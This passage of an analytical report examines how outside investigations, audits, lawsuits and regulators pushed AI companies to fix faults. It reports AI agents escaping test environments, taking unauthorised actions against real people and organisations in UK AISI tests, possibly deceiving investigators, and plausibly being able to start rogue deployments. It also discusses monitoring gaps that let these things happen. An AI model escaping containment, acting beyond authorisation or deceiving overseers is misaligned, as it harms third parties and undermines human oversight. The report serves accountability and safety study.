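The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about what the models did and why, including one OpenAI had requested on whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. On 27 June, staff decided to let the hacking test continue. That decision fell within the agreed dates but outside the agreed questions, so the investigators can't explain why OpenAI's warnings led to no action.

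Critics complained online that three people with six days and narrow terms could not hold OpenAI to account. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms, and could decide whether to invite the investigators again. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the activity. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

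The investigators acknowledged most of these limits in their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also wrote that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use the main model either. Reading so much material by hand would have been impossible in the time available. The investigators admitted they could not rule out that Sol had deceived them, though they had not caught it lying.

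Those answers are a reasonable defence of the investigators, but the terms are still narrow. METR itself had asked for considerably more in a proposal that The Decoder described, and Anthropic later agreed to some of it.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, announced July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |
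| Use of the models involved | Yes | Not the main one | Planned for the relevant models |
| Transcripts | Complete records | About 1,300 | Includes some from outside the incident dates |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | May share confidential information |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | Not specified |

Investigators working on Anthropic's terms should be able to say more about causes. But they still depend on an invitation, unlike air crash investigators, who don't need the airline's permission to return.

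### Warnings without a scandal

METR had already tried a form of outside review that did not depend on an accident. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. The companies could withhold their own secrets but could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

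That was more independence than METR had previously had, and it plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. But the warning seems to have had less effect than the break-in two months later. METR had described agents escaping from test environments at several developers, yet Anthropic began its large search of old cyber tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. The companies may have made other, unannounced changes. Some of the evidence had come from the companies themselves, so their staff may have learned less from the report than the public did.

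A general warning might achieve less than a report that names a victim and a date, which gives staff something to search for. METR, for example, judged that agents "plausibly" had the means to start a small rogue deployment. An executive can agree with that judgment and still not know what to do next.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident that summer. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), a security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, starting on 25 July. AISI published its account on 4 August.

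AISI responded because its own staff were alarmed and willing to stop, not because a victim or journalist had exposed it. OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier may have made them more alert. AISI was less successful at prevention. It had deliberately allowed internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. It began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

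AISI's findings were also outside evidence about Anthropic's model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35. The numbers are small and the test was unusual, but the findings made it harder to attribute Mythos 5's behaviour entirely to Irregular's mistake, because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. This probably helped move Anthropic towards its September view, although Anthropic has not said so.

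### What happened when researchers named companies in an audit

A single case can't show whether exposure makes a company fix a problem, because nobody knows what the company would have done otherwise. The best comparison comes from face-analysis software, which guesses traits such as a person's sex from a photograph. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service, on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

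Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 test | August 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
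| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the audit had all improved a lot, while Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named, were still roughly where the named companies had started. Amazon and Kairos could have read the published audit and tested their own products, so the information alone doesn't seem to have been enough. This suggests pressure was the cause. However, the researchers had also sent the named companies their results before publication, so they had more specific information as well as more embarrassment.

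The comparison is also weak because it covers only five companies, which were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 scores, so we can't rule out that they improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so their systems may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

Later work gives some support to this last worry. *Two-Face* (2022), by Siddharth Jaiswal and colleagues, retested commercial face systems on a set of celebrity photographs from an earlier audit. Accuracy had fallen on some tasks, and bias in guessing people's ages had grown. A company can therefore fix a fault found by an audit without looking for others.

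Companies named in an audit don't always accept its findings quickly. Amazon disputed the second audit's method when the audit came out. More than a year later, in June 2020, it suspended police use of its face recognition product during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder.

A much larger test by the evaluation lab Transluce, using conversations with 690,853 simulated users in distress, found broad improvement among chatbots. Platformer reports that GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Claude and Gemini had improved similarly. Among current models, Grok 4.5 did worst, at 36%. This suggests that companies can greatly reduce such a fault when they work on it, but the study didn't compare companies that had been exposed with companies that hadn't.

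Unreleased agents would be harder to audit this way. Raji and Buolamwini could test the face products because companies were selling them. Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured how often its research prototype left its test environment.

### Regulators, prosecutors and lawsuits

Platformer credits lawsuits for part of the chatbots' improvement and argues that technology companies are more likely to fix their products when they might be sued. OpenAI's response to one lawsuit fits this argument well. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September.

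OpenAI could hardly have designed all this in a month, so some of the work had probably started before the lawsuit. The lawsuit may have sped up that work or given the people doing it a stronger case for engineers' time. Lawsuits can't explain all of the improvement across the industry, because Anthropic's models improved too, even though the best-known cases over suicides targeted OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. Anthropic may have learned from its rivals' lawsuits, or acted because it cared about the problem.

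Lawsuits can also discourage the first steps of escalation. A tester's written warning helps colleagues find a fault, but if the fault later hurts somebody, the warning also helps that person prove that the company knew about it. A company worried about this may tell staff to raise concerns by phone, which leaves no written record to search when someone reports another problem.

Regulators have more influence when they can withhold something a company wants. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The authority had clear legal power and a short list of demands, which made a quick response likely.

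In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are their states' chief legal officers, got a different kind of change from OpenAI. The company needed them not to block its plan to restructure its business, and they had written to it the month before about deaths linked to chatbots. Under the terms they accepted, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. These terms don't fix any particular fault, but they give people another place to take a warning.

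A letter from a politician is weaker, because a single senator can't compel an answer. Two days after Meta's disclosure, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator from Delaware, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. She asked how Meta contained its models, how it detected unusual behaviour, and who could authorise tests with reduced safeguards. Such questions may still help the head of safety, who can tell colleagues that the company will have to say something about who approves these tests.

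Companies sometimes ask for rules. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web reports that researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted the rule, since disclosing incidents would put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to do the same. But the researchers' finding shows why people outside a company need to be able to check what it reports.

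### Do companies act only when exposed?

Six of the ten cautious decisions compared earlier had no known outside trigger: the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay, the Opus 4 safeguards, the limited release of Mythos, and the rollback, freeze and staff reassignment of early 2026. Anthropic's summer pauses clearly followed OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's three decisions are mixed, because its own tests or monitors produced the findings but the company was under heavy scrutiny after the break-in. The record therefore doesn't show that companies act cautiously only when something outside prompts them.

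Anthropic made all six unprompted decisions, and much of what is known about them comes from Anthropic. They show that a company can act on internal findings alone, but they are weak evidence of how often companies do.

Outside exposure seems to matter most when a company already knows about a fault and has decided to tolerate it. OpenAI executives had received employees' warnings about unmonitored tests but put release dates first. The company required monitoring for such tests after the break-in. Users' complaints about GPT-4o led the company to act within a weekend, though testers' unease had not. The face analysis companies could have measured their own error rates at any time, and those that researchers named greatly reduced them soon afterwards.

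Exposure also affects what companies publish, perhaps more than what they fix. Google had dealt with its three break-ins weeks before the press found out. Anthropic rolled back the Mythos training run in February but described this publicly at the end of August, while explaining its response to the summer's incidents. Anyone who judges companies by their announcements will therefore overestimate how much of their caution comes from outside pressure.
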